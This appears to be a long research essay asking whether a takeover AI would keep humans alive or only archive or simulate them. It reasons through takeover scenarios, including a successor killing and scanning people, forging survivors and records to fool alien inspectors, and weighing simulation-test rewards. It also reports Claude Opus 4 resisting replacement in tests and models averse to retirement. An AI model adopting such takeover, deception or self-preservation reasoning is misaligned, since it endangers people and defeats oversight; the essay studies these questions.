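A successor would have no reason to restart a human population unless it needed people for something. Some arguments for preserving humans are based on what people can produce, such as information about how an evolved species behaves, help after a disaster, or a warning that a plan is flawed. If an archive or a simulation can produce the same things, those arguments don't favour keeping anyone alive.

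### Studying humans to predict aliens

In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, a user asked for examples of the claim that AIs will need humans. Tim Tyler replied that he thought many kinds of superintelligence would study their own origins intensely, because the species that built them would give them clues about aliens they might meet later. He expected them to preserve their history and run simulations of it, even if their only goal was to get gold atoms.

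Another user objected that one generation of humans would provide more than enough data, and that a generation is almost nothing compared with how long an AI might last. Tyler thought the AI could study humans for billions of years, since aliens might threaten its survival and the clues humans offer about them would be hard to exhaust. A critic replied that even an inexhaustible subject would be worth studying only if it were the best use of the AI's next unit of resources. The AI could instead study other AIs, which would exist anyway, or design new life forms to test particular hypotheses. It could also raise or simulate a few humans and try many scenarios on them, whereas real history happened only once.

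Carl Shulman agreed that an AI might study humans for this reason, but he expected the research to use only a tiny share of an interstellar civilization's resources, because modelling aliens would have diminishing returns. He also pointed out that this motive would not protect the people being studied and, if anything, suggests they would have short lives of the poor quality that was normal in the past.

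Shulman's point about diminishing returns is stronger for humans than for most subjects, because humans are only one species. Suppose the successor wants to predict how aggressive an unknown alien species will be, and its only evidence is how aggressive people are. Roughly,

expected squared error = B + W/n

where B reflects how much intelligent species differ from each other, W is how much people differ from each other, and n is the number of people studied. If B and W are both 400, studying 100 people gives an error of 404, and studying 8 billion gives an error of 400. The rest of the error comes from having seen only one species, and more humans can't reduce it.

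Tyler was mostly interested in history, which can't be reduced to an average. But studying history requires records and perhaps simulations, so his argument requires no more than an archive. One participant complained that the discussion treated simulated humans as equivalent to living ones without justification. Whether they are equivalent depends on what the successor wants to know.

### Old questions and new ones

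A successor could use records to answer a question if somebody had already answered it or left the evidence behind. For example, it could look up how long people took to get from the steam engine to the computer, and nobody alive could tell it much more. It could also make new measurements on old material, such as by sequencing genes from frozen tissue.

Other questions require someone to respond. If the successor picks up a strange signal and wants to know how an evolved species would react, no archive contains the reaction, because nobody has heard the signal. The successor would have to ask living people or run a model of them. A faithful emulation would be the ideal model, but nobody has made one of a human. The best evidence so far on modelling people comes from language models that imitate them, which researchers have tested extensively because they could make surveys much cheaper.

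### Imitating particular people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person's responses were.

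To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview, other survey answers, or both, and asked it to answer as the person would. They used GPT-4o at first and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. The newer results for the General Social Survey were:

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
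| Model given only demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation without special training therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people as well as they match themselves. Studies often report accuracy as a share of people's own consistency, which makes the results look better. This simulation scores 92% on that measure, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%.

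Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half, the model had to rely on general information about people. Deleting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, which suggests that the answers depend mostly on a few broad facts about a person.

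The simulations were much worse at predicting people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulation missed people's choices by an average of 0.29, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone, which missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulated players repeatedly chose more like someone who only wants to maximise earnings. Three of the paper's authors later founded a company that sells simulations of people, but they report this failure plainly.

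In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built similar simulations, called *digital twins*, of 2,058 Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 survey questions. The twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers. Some of the same researchers invited participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects ranging from privacy to luxury goods. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the disappointing results.

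The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Twins averaged 0.748 across all the outcomes, but random answers scored 0.629 and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. A model given only demographics scored 0.746, so hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and money added almost nothing to accuracy. They did help the twins to rank people. The correlation between twins' and people's answers rose from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with the full data, which is still low.

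Peng and colleagues found five distortions. The twins were too alike, relied on demographic stereotypes, and matched educated and well-off people best. They were also more favourable towards technology and other people than the humans they were modelled on, and too rational and well informed. In one study, the twins failed to show a default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option. They showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment, probably because the model's training data described it. A successor that tested its simulated people only on famous experiments would greatly overestimate their accuracy.

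Park and colleagues got better results for individuals. Their best simulations matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64% of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic model than to their own humans. The newer model and the interviews may explain some of the difference. It is probably also because the General Social Survey questions are familiar, while most of the 19 studies used new material. New material is the better test for this purpose, since a successor could look up many of the old answers.

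### Models trained to behave like people

Most of these studies used models that companies had trained to be helpful and correct, which may be the wrong kind of model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Training a model to be an assistant consistently made it worse at predicting what people did, especially in reasoning tasks, where people make mistakes that the assistant has learned to avoid. The gap was wider in newer generations of models. Before this training, though, each generation was better at predicting people than the last.

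Binz and colleagues also gave the models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, but this made almost no difference to predictions of individuals' behaviour. These facts contain much less information than a two-hour interview, so the result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues. It does suggest that a successor couldn't recreate someone from basic demographic facts alone.

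Binz and others took the opposite approach in *Centaur* (2024), training an open language model on the choices of about 60,000 people in psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, could predict people's choices when the researchers changed the story around a task. The training also made its internal activity a better predictor of human brain activity. In the 2026 tests, Centaur predicted people better than the original model did on tasks outside its training data.

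*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that nobody can interpret Centaur's performance without carefully examining what it was trained on. That is fair, particularly if the aim is to show that Centaur thinks as people do. A successor that only wanted predictions might not care how Centaur made them, as long as they stayed accurate on new tasks. But the twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1. Training on what people in general do may not be enough to reproduce what Ana would do.

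### Predicting groups

A successor interested in evolved species might not care about Ana in particular. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a group, and models do much better at some group-level tasks. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. It predicted which treatments would have larger effects about as well as pooled human forecasts did. It did well even on studies that were not public before its training ended, so it can't just have memorized the results. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects.

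However, the model consistently exaggerated the size of the effects. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best simulations also typically overestimated effects about fivefold. A successor that used simulated people to find out which of two messages would frighten people more might get the right answer and still be badly wrong about how frightened they would be.

Simulated opinion polls have done worse. Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that they estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) adds that they exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

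Simulations again match real polls better on familiar questions than on new ones. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that one system came within about two points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and on which party people would vote for. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a typical error of 8.3 points for simulated data across 14 races, against 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight published both reports and sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in these results, but they agree with Pew's.

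Simulating more people doesn't remove a mistake that they all get from the same model, because a larger sample only averages out random differences between them. When Morris and colleagues increased their simulated sample from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Peng and colleagues calculate that their several hundred simulated twins estimated an average answer about as accurately as ten real people would.

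### Why a model needs real people to check it

The simulated polls were accurate on some questions and far off on others. Nothing in the answers showed which were accurate, and the researchers found out by asking people. A successor could make far better models than these, but *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of inputs fully captures a person. The successor would still need a way to find out which missing details mattered.

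Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use simulations alongside people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls replacing human subjects with simulated ones unreliable and focuses on other uses of the models' predictions. One approach is to simulate a large group, question a small number of real people, and correct the simulation using the differences between their answers and those of their simulated twins.

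This reduces how many real people a study needs, but there is a limit. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) explains that it depends on how closely twins track their own humans. If r is the correlation between the two sets of answers, and the researchers can simulate as many twins as they like, the standard result for estimating an average is

people needed with twins = people needed without twins × (1 − r²)

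At the correlation of 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found, a study that would have needed 1,000 people still needs about 961. At a correlation of 0.9, it needs 190. It needs no people only if the twins are perfect or the successor accepts errors that it can't measure.

The successor might eventually be willing to rely on a model of people. If the model passes 3,000 tests on new questions without a serious mistake, the successor can be about 95% confident that the model's rate of serious mistakes is below one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests. This confidence extends only to questions like those in the tests. A model that had passed 3 million tests about shopping might still predict poorly how people would react to aliens.

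The need for checks could end sooner if the successor understood why people behave as they do. Until 2019, the kilogram was the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris, and laboratories had to compare their standards with it. Over a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by around 50 micrograms. Scientists then redefined the kilogram using a constant of nature, so laboratories no longer needed the cylinder. Living humans might similarly serve as a successor's reference standard until it could derive their behaviour from the biology of the brain.

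So the knowledge argument gives a successor some reason to keep living people while it is still learning to model them. It might need only a few thousand, and perhaps only for decades or centuries. Once those people were gone, the successor would be in a position closer to that of *InterviewSim* (2026), which describes a method for simulating real people from archived public interviews. It could keep improving its models of the dead, but it could test them only against answers they had already given.

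### Backup after a failure

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, gave an early version of the backup argument. According to an interviewer who took part in the 2012 discussion, Vinge thought that if all the machines disappeared, people would eventually build up to a singularity again because it is in our nature, so keeping humans around would be a kind of backup system. He also thought it would be very hard for machines to get rid of everything that depended on living things.

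That dependence would protect people early on. A new successor might need them to run power stations and repair chip factories, which frozen brains can't do. But the successor would presumably build robots for those jobs as soon as it could, after which it would need people for them only if its own systems failed.

A dormant archive is useful after a failure only if something is left to open it. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway stores spare copies of the world's crop seeds. After the Syrian war cut researchers off from their seed collection in Aleppo, they withdrew some of their spares in 2015 and grew them elsewhere. This worked because there were still researchers and farmers to retrieve and plant the seeds.

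A successor could try to avoid this problem with storage that activates automatically. For example, a vault could monitor a regular signal and start growing embryos or running emulations if the signal stopped for ten years. The emulations would need robots to act outside their computer, and the embryos would need all the machinery for gestating and raising children.

| What goes wrong | Dormant archive | Self-starting storage | Living humans |
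| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The successor works but lacks some human skill | helps if it recorded the skill | helps if it recorded the skill | help if they still have the skill |
| Some of the successor's systems fail | helps, since the others can open it | helps | help |
| All of the successor's systems fail | no help | helps if the vault doesn't share the fault | help if they can survive without the successor |
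| A disaster destroys the Earth | helps if there are copies elsewhere | helps if there are vaults elsewhere | help if some live elsewhere |

The vault would have to work the first time anyone needed it, possibly after a very long wait. If it had a 1% chance of breaking in any century, and nobody repaired it, it would have a 37% chance of still working after 10,000 years. With ten separate vaults, the chance that at least one still worked would be about 99%, but after 100,000 years it would be less than one in 2,000. The successor would need to inspect and repair the vaults, and each visit could pass on to them whatever fault later destroyed the successor. All ten might also fail because of the same design mistake.

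Living people maintain themselves and train their own replacements, which is an advantage if the wait is long. But this applies only if they can live without the successor. Keeping a few thousand people takes the fewest resources in a space habitat, but if the successor supplied their air, they would die soon after it failed. A useful human backup would need its own farms, tools and engineers, and probably a planet. That would take far more resources than the small habitat assumed in the argument that humans are easy to keep.

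It's also unclear what humans would restore. Vinge's argument shows at most that they would build new machines. If the old successor's goal was to make paperclips and the new one's was to make stamps, the old one would have gained nothing. People who had survived the old one's rule might deliberately build something very different. For a successor pursuing its own goals, dormant copies of itself in the same kind of self-starting vault would be a better backup.

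Living humans would still be useful if a superintelligence's backup copies all had the same fault, since people could repair a copy and switch it on. They would have to be able to find it, understand it and want it back. The superintelligence might think this likely enough to justify the resources needed to keep humans alive, but it would also have to consider the risk that people who could rebuild a superintelligence would do so while the old one was still running. Backups that start themselves carry a similar risk, because a false alarm could release a rival.

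### Independent judgement

*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter by James Miller and Turchin, argues that even a superintelligence could have blind spots. Its makers might have steered it away from certain subjects, or its training might have left gaps by chance. A mind built on different assumptions would be best placed to notice these blind spots. After a stroke, one of the two writers asked relatives to watch for lapses he might miss, although his thinking seemed intact. The letter also suggests that humans could look for weaknesses in the superintelligence's plans before an enemy found them.

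The writers think they are probably living in a simulation that the successor already runs. They ask it to keep the simulation going and make people smarter. They therefore assume that simulated people can provide useful judgement, and their argument gives a successor no particular reason to keep biological people.

A second opinion is more useful when the two judges make different mistakes. Suppose the successor misses 10% of the flaws in its plans, and so does a panel of humans. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the flaws get past both. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, 5.5% get past both. If they always miss the same flaws, the panel catches nothing that the successor missed.

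Today's digital twins would be a poor substitute for a panel of people. Peng and colleagues measured the distance between sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins' answers were 0.252 away from those of the people they were imitating, but only 0.175 away from those the same model gave with no information about anyone. A successor that consulted a thousand such twins would mostly be consulting one model a thousand times. If that model were the successor itself, the twins would probably share its blind spots.

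A faithful emulation wouldn't have this problem, because its opinions would come from a human brain. But the successor would decide what the emulation saw, whether to edit it, and which emulations to keep running. Even an honest successor could ruin the panel by keeping the emulations whose advice seemed sensible and switching off the rest. It would gradually lose the ones that objected for reasons it couldn't understand, and those are the objections it would most need to hear.

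Living humans have the same weakness if a successor controls their lives. It could shape their views over a few generations by choosing what they learned at school and rewarding those who agreed with it. Emulations might even be easier to protect. The successor could seal a set of unedited scans, use digital fingerprints to check that no file had changed, and choose the panel by lottery. Unlike biological people, each emulation could also start from its original state for every new question, so it wouldn't have time to learn what the successor liked to hear.

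However, sealing the scans wouldn't protect against errors made while creating them. If the successor missed some feature of the brain that affects judgement, every emulation might lack it. Living people would still have it, which is another reason to keep some of them for comparison, at least until the successor had good evidence that its emulations disagreed with it as often as real people did, and about the same things.

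Purpose-built minds might do better than either. Yudkowsky and Soares' view that a superintelligence could design advisers more varied than humans has some support from Go. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program found a way of surrounding stones that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

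The letter cites similar research, also from 2022, in which adding one or two meaningless stones to the board caused a superhuman program to blunder. Software searched for these positions too, although amateur players could usually see that the program's move was bad. In both cases, people suspected a weakness and decided to look for it. Their contribution was real, but it's hard to tell how much of it a different AI could have supplied.

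A successor designing its own critics would have trouble varying anything it had never noticed. It could avoid this problem by leaving part of the design to chance, for instance by evolving minds in simulated worlds without choosing which ones survived. Humans have the advantage of having already evolved without the successor's involvement. But a successor that had learned from human writing might share many human blind spots, and minds from an unrelated simulated world would then be more independent of it than people are.

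The successor's plans might also be too complicated for people to judge. Miller and Turchin suggest making humans smarter. But the successor would have to make the improvements, and the more it changed how people think, the more likely they would be to share its mistakes.

The successor could compare its possible advisers by planting flaws in old plans and recording which flaws each group caught. If living humans regularly caught flaws that emulations and purpose-built minds missed, humans would add value even if they did worse on average. But the successor could plant only flaws it already understood, so humans might do badly on the test and still be the only ones to notice a kind of flaw it had never imagined.

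## Whether reputation, precedent and agreements require living humans

A good enough emulation could give a successor a forecast or a second opinion. But some reasons for keeping humans depend on how the successor treats them. It might want a good reputation, worry about how its own creations will treat it, or have made a promise. If it killed everyone to make an archive, it might damage its reputation, set a dangerous precedent for its creations, or break its promise, however good the archive was.

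### Judges the successor has never met

The argument from reputation starts from the premise that a successor would know little about its neighbours. The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues have suggested that some alien civilizations expand so fast that the light from their expansion arrives only shortly before they do. If they are right, a successor could see no sign of other civilizations and still not be alone. Humanity may also have appeared early, and other civilizations may appear later.

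Alien civilizations might judge an AI successor by how it treated its makers. If it killed them, other civilizations might see it as a threat and refuse to trade or ally with it. Some people therefore think that even an indifferent AI might adopt a policy they call "preserve progenitors", though they don't claim this is likely. The policy could make sense even if there are no aliens, as long as the AI can't rule them out.

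The strength of this argument depends on how the successor makes decisions. If it considers only what its actions cause, it will spare humans only if it expects someone to find out and respond. If it treats its own choices as evidence about its future, it might spare them or kill them, since killing its makers could be a sign that it is the ruthless kind of AI that survives. Sparing them appeals most to an AI that expects similar AIs elsewhere to reach the same decision it does, because its choice to spare its makers would mean that those AIs probably spare theirs. Such an AI should also consider that if its neighbours all archived anyone weaker instead of keeping them alive, it would be in danger whenever it met a stronger one, however carefully that neighbour kept its records.

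Yudkowsky and Soares don't think other powers would care if an AI killed humans. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, they argue that AIs from different stars would probably be about evenly matched, because technology has limits and a superintelligence would reach them fairly quickly. These AIs would deal with each other for benefits they could verify. Humans aren't smart enough to take part in such deals, so killing them would not make an AI look like a traitor to other AIs.

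Aliens might disapprove of what happened to humanity, but not enough to refuse to trade with its successor. Relations between countries suggest this is possible. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling and won in March 2014, and the two countries signed a trade agreement that July.

### Real survivors and forged ones

If some aliens care how a successor treated its makers, they will want to know whether the humans they meet are survivors or replacements. Miller and colleagues note that aliens may already be watching Earth. The paper also mentions old radio signals, but these would help only aliens who are fairly close.

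Strong television signals began in the 1930s, so they have travelled about 90 light years. Matolcsi (2024) estimates in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common they would already have taken over Earth.

At that distance, a successor and the aliens would meet about halfway after 50 million years, if both expanded at close to the speed of light. Light that left Earth during the takeover would reach the meeting point at about the same time as the successor, which couldn't alter it on the way. But the aliens would need a telescope array more than 20 million kilometres across to see Earth as more than a dot. They might notice that the oceans had boiled away, but they would probably miss a quiet programme of scanning and killing.

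The successor would have controlled nearly all the other evidence for 50 million years. In the 1980s and 1990s a British con man, John Drewe, sold fake modern paintings by slipping false records into museum archives in London. Experts who checked a painting's history found the documents he had planted. A successor would be in a much stronger position, since it would control the archives and the people in them. It could grow humans from stored genomes, add the mutations that an unbroken population would have built up, and teach them a false history, so that they would sincerely tell visitors that humanity had never died out.

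Real survivors would also have limits as witnesses. After about 2 million generations, nobody alive would have met the people who built the successor, so aliens who wanted to question those people would need an archive. A living population could still offer an unbroken history, so a successor that cared about its reputation might keep both the population and the archive.

Aliens would also struggle to find out whether the survivors had good lives. A successor could keep real humans in misery and alter their brains so that they smiled for visitors. If faking happiness is easy, aliens will ignore smiling humans, and the successor will gain nothing by treating people well. A successor that treated them well could invite outsiders to inspect, but by the time any arrived it would have had millions of years to prepare. Witnesses would be most useful during the takeover itself, and the only independent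 ones might be aliens already watching. If the successor thinks such watchers are likely, faking the evidence would be pointless.

### When keeping people alive is too cheap to prove anything

Keeping humans alive might take so few resources that it reveals little about a successor's character. A billionaire who gives $100 to charity may only want to look generous. Similarly, even an untrustworthy successor would give up a billionth of its resources if it expected to gain more by being trusted.

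For example, suppose aliens think that 20% of successors are trustworthy. They expect 90% of the trustworthy ones to keep their makers alive, and 60% of the others to do so for show. If the aliens find living makers, the chance that the successor is trustworthy is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

which is only slightly above the 20% they started with. But if they find that the makers are dead, the chance falls to about 6%. Keeping people alive would then do little to improve a successor's reputation, but killing them could do a lot of damage. An archive wouldn't prevent that damage if the aliens knew how the successor had made it.

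Sparing people is stronger evidence that a successor is trustworthy if it does so when the sacrifice and risk are greatest. A successor that has just taken control holds only one planet and may still be vulnerable to its makers. If only 10% of untrustworthy successors would spare people then, finding survivors raises the chance that the successor is trustworthy to 69%. Aliens therefore have a practical reason to care whether the people they find were spared or recreated. A population recreated a million years later would show only that the successor was generous once this required little sacrifice.

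### Inspecting minds instead

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds and check whether they are honest. The AIs could also redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third AI that they both trust. If so, aliens would not need to ask what had happened to the humans who made an AI to find out whether it would keep a bargain.

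Inspection could also be dangerous. A successor that opened its mind to a stranger might reveal weaknesses, and the stranger might show it a mind designed to deceive. Neither would know at first which of them was more advanced. Showing that the successor's makers are still alive would be less informative than opening its mind, but would expose fewer weaknesses.

If inspecting the successor's mind did work, aliens who wanted only a reliable trading partner would not need living humans as evidence. But it would make having kept people alive more important to aliens who cared about the makers for their own sake, because they could search the successor's memories for a massacre. Forged survivors would then fool them only if the successor had thoroughly erased those memories.

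### What a distant buyer would want

A successor might hope to sell humans to aliens rather than impress them. Soares thinks selling copies of brain states to nearby aliens is more likely than any of the more elaborate bargains people have proposed. He imagines buyers offering a star for a copy of an AI's makers. An AI that expected such offers would have a reason to make that copy.

In this market, scans can still be sold after the originals are killed. A kind buyer who wants to give the makers another life can start with scans, and so can a buyer who wants to study how an evolved species thinks. Soares expects that many aliens would buy people for "alien reasons", which might have nothing to do with the people's welfare. These buyers might prefer scans because they are easier to transport, copy and edit.

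A kind buyer has a reason to pay less for an archive than for living people. In the 1990s, Christian charities bought the freedom of thousands of enslaved people in Sudan. Critics argued that the payments encouraged more kidnapping, and journalists later reported that some of the people sold had never been slaves. Aliens who paid a star for any set of scans would likewise make it more profitable to kill and scan a species, and some sellers might offer scans of invented species.

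If the aliens instead offered ten stars for living makers and one for scans, a successor that took the offer seriously could gain nine more stars by keeping people alive than by keeping only scans. But it might still agree with the commenter on Greenblatt's notes that scans would suit most buyers.

Living people might have one commercial advantage over scans. After the successor sells a scan, the buyer can copy it and sell the copies, so the price could soon fall to almost nothing. Only the successor could offer the original population. That would be valuable to a buyer who preferred originals to copies, as some art collectors do, but nobody knows whether aliens would.

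### What would pass a simulated test

Matolcsi proposes a test that humans could run themselves. If humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and comes to control a large part of the universe, it would run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has just taken over. If the AI leaves the simulated humans alone, humanity would reward it with planets in the real universe. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to spare the real humans too.

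To get the full reward, the AI has to stop anyone from building other dangerous AIs and then change its own code so that it will never harm humans. It has to make this change before it is smart enough to work out whether it is being tested. It must also let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.

Matolcsi says how much he would pay for different outcomes:

| What the AI does | Reward in planets |
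| --- | --- |
| Leaves everyone alive and free, and improves Earth in ways people accept | up to 20 |
| Leaves everyone alive and free | 10 |
| Kills half of humanity and leaves the rest free | about 5 |
| Leaves only a small population alive and free | 2 |
| Kills everyone but runs uploads of them | 2, if the uploads have experiences like people's |
| Stores everyone and runs nobody | no payment offered |

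Keeping an archive that nobody runs would therefore earn no reward, and running the uploads would earn a fifth of the reward for leaving people alone. Matolcsi says the part of him that wants this deal is the part that doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

Even on these terms, an AI might choose uploads. If it is in a test, sparing everyone earns it eight more planets than running uploads does. If it isn't, sparing everyone means giving up the Earth, while running uploads takes very little. With *p* as the chance that it is in a test, sparing everyone is better only if

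8*p* > 1 − *p*

or if *p* is above one in nine, about 11%. At 5%, the AI would do best to take the Earth and run everyone as uploads. The examiners could fix this by offering more for living people. They might have to offer far more if the main loss from sparing people is delay. Matolcsi thinks that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within its reach, and that successful humans could afford to pay it several times that. But if the payment for uploads rose by the same amount, the AI would still have no reason to prefer living people.

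Soares doubts that an AI would expect simulators to reward it for kindness to humans, since they might equally reward it for pursuing its own goals well. Yudkowsky and Soares add that some alien might be upset if the AI didn't kill humans. Matolcsi replies that whoever simulates Earth just before powerful AI arrives is quite likely to be descended from people like us. This seems a reasonable guess, but an AI could accept it and still not know whether those descendants would want humans kept alive or be happy with uploads.

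Turchin would settle part of that question in advance by having any promise to run such tests state that an AI that "merely freezes all humans" is not friendly. An AI that had read the promise couldn't assume that a store of frozen brains would pass. This is probably the easiest way to strengthen the case for living humans, because it takes only one sentence and would apply however good the archive was.

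However, the rule could backfire if it rewarded an AI no more for freezing people than for destroying them. Economists similarly point out that if robbery carries the same sentence as murder, a robber has less reason to leave witnesses alive. An AI that had already decided not to spare people would have no reason to preserve their brains, the fallback Turchin requests in his letter. The examiners could instead give a small reward for frozen brains, a larger one for uploads living good lives, and a much larger one for living people.

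Archiving people is also riskier for a successor being tested in a simulation than for one that might meet aliens. A successor that learned aliens were coming might have time to revive everyone before the aliens arrived, but examiners running a simulation would have watched the killing as it happened.

### Whether archiving humans sets a precedent

A successor might not be able to control all the AIs it creates. Chakrabarti points out that because nothing travels faster than light, AIs sent to distant stars could develop different goals before the successor found out. He suggests that by sparing humans, the successor would help establish a norm against eliminating one's creators. AIs that expected their own creations to follow the norm would then have a reason to follow it too.

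If the successor archives its makers instead, it sets a precedent that creators can be put into storage when they get in the way. Whether it should worry about being stored itself depends on its goals. An AI that wants to make paperclips can't make any while it is stored on a disk, so storage is almost as bad for it as deletion. But an AI that cared only about the survival of its code might not mind.

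The precedent of keeping humans alive wouldn't be worth much to the paperclip maker either. Suppose it gives humans a billionth of its resources, and there is a 10% chance that its creations will overpower it and treat it the same way, leaving it a billionth of the resources. On average it would get back a tenth of what it gave, and on these assumptions it could never get back more than it gave. It would prefer a norm under which creators stay in charge, but it has already broken that norm by taking control from humans.

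The argument is much stronger for an AI that mainly wants to keep running, because even a billionth of the resources would be plenty for that. If being left running rather than stored was worth nearly everything to it, keeping people alive would be worthwhile even if the precedent had only a one-in-a-million chance of saving it. This still assumes that the AIs it creates would care about precedent. A powerful AI that saw an advantage in deleting its creator might not care how that creator had treated someone else.

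### How people treat retired AI models

Humans are already setting a precedent of their own. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it had released, and of future models used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model again. Anthropic called the promise a "small and low-cost first step" and explained that it couldn't keep every old model available for use because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models.

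Anthropic stores its old models instead of running them because storage takes far fewer resources. This is close to the archive objection, except that humans are archiving AIs. Anthropic also interviews models before they retire and records their preferences, but it didn't commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who would miss a model.

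*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, partly because many of them were fond of it. The model had said it would like to go on sharing its thoughts, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company made no similar commitment for other models. In late November 2026, its *Model deprecations* page listed six others as recently retired, and requests to them fail. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

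If a successor copied this policy, it would archive nearly everyone and keep alive only the few it found most appealing. *The Obsolescence Cycle*, a 2026 forum post, warns that the way people treat "obsolete" models might eventually be "reflected back to us". A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggests restarting old models occasionally, which would resemble waking archived humans for a day now and then.

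Models and humans differ in ways that mostly make storage worse for humans. A file of weights is complete, so a restarted model can do exactly what it did before, but nobody knows whether a brain scan would be enough to restart a person. Storage would also interrupt a person's life, whereas a model has no life between conversations. Anthropic is uncertain whether its models have any moral status, while few people doubt that humans do. A successor that wanted to treat people as Anthropic treats models would at least need an archive from which it could reliably restore people.

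Storage may also bother some models. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that many older Claude models seem strongly averse to being retired and that newer ones seem much less so. Starlight wrote the essay on behalf of Anima Labs, which opposes retiring models. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic, but they may instead have learned in training to talk about retirement more calmly. Either way, a later AI looking back on this history might not conclude that storage is a kindness.

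Even a sincere promise to store something may not last. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström imagines a company that has promised to keep a model's weights and discovers, after releasing the model, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because someone could steal them or the model could escape. He concludes that the company should break its promise, and probably shouldn't have made it. A successor could reason the same way about an archive of humans if it thought a rival might steal the archive and revive people who knew how to build another superintelligence.

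Anthropic gives safety as one of its reasons for preserving models. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent its replacement. Promising to store models might make such behaviour less likely. A successor would have a similar reason to make promises to humans, but only while they could still cause it trouble.

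### Agreements with people who can answer back

Besides evidence of its good character, people can offer a successor work, trade, or an agreement not to fight it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law humans and AIs are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. To keep the peace, they propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides can make many small trades that benefit both.

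Repeated trade can make peace worthwhile because an attack would end the trade. Suppose trade with humans brings a successor 10 units of value a year, and the successor values each year's trade 5% less than the previous year's. All future trade is then worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 units. If attacking and seizing everything humans own would bring 150 units, the successor does better to keep trading.

People in storage don't trade, so the 200 units disappear and the successor loses nothing by taking what they own or deleting them. Emulations that worked for the successor would still provide the 200 units, but it could get their work without paying them. Living people also lose this protection if the successor finds a cheaper way to get what they provide.

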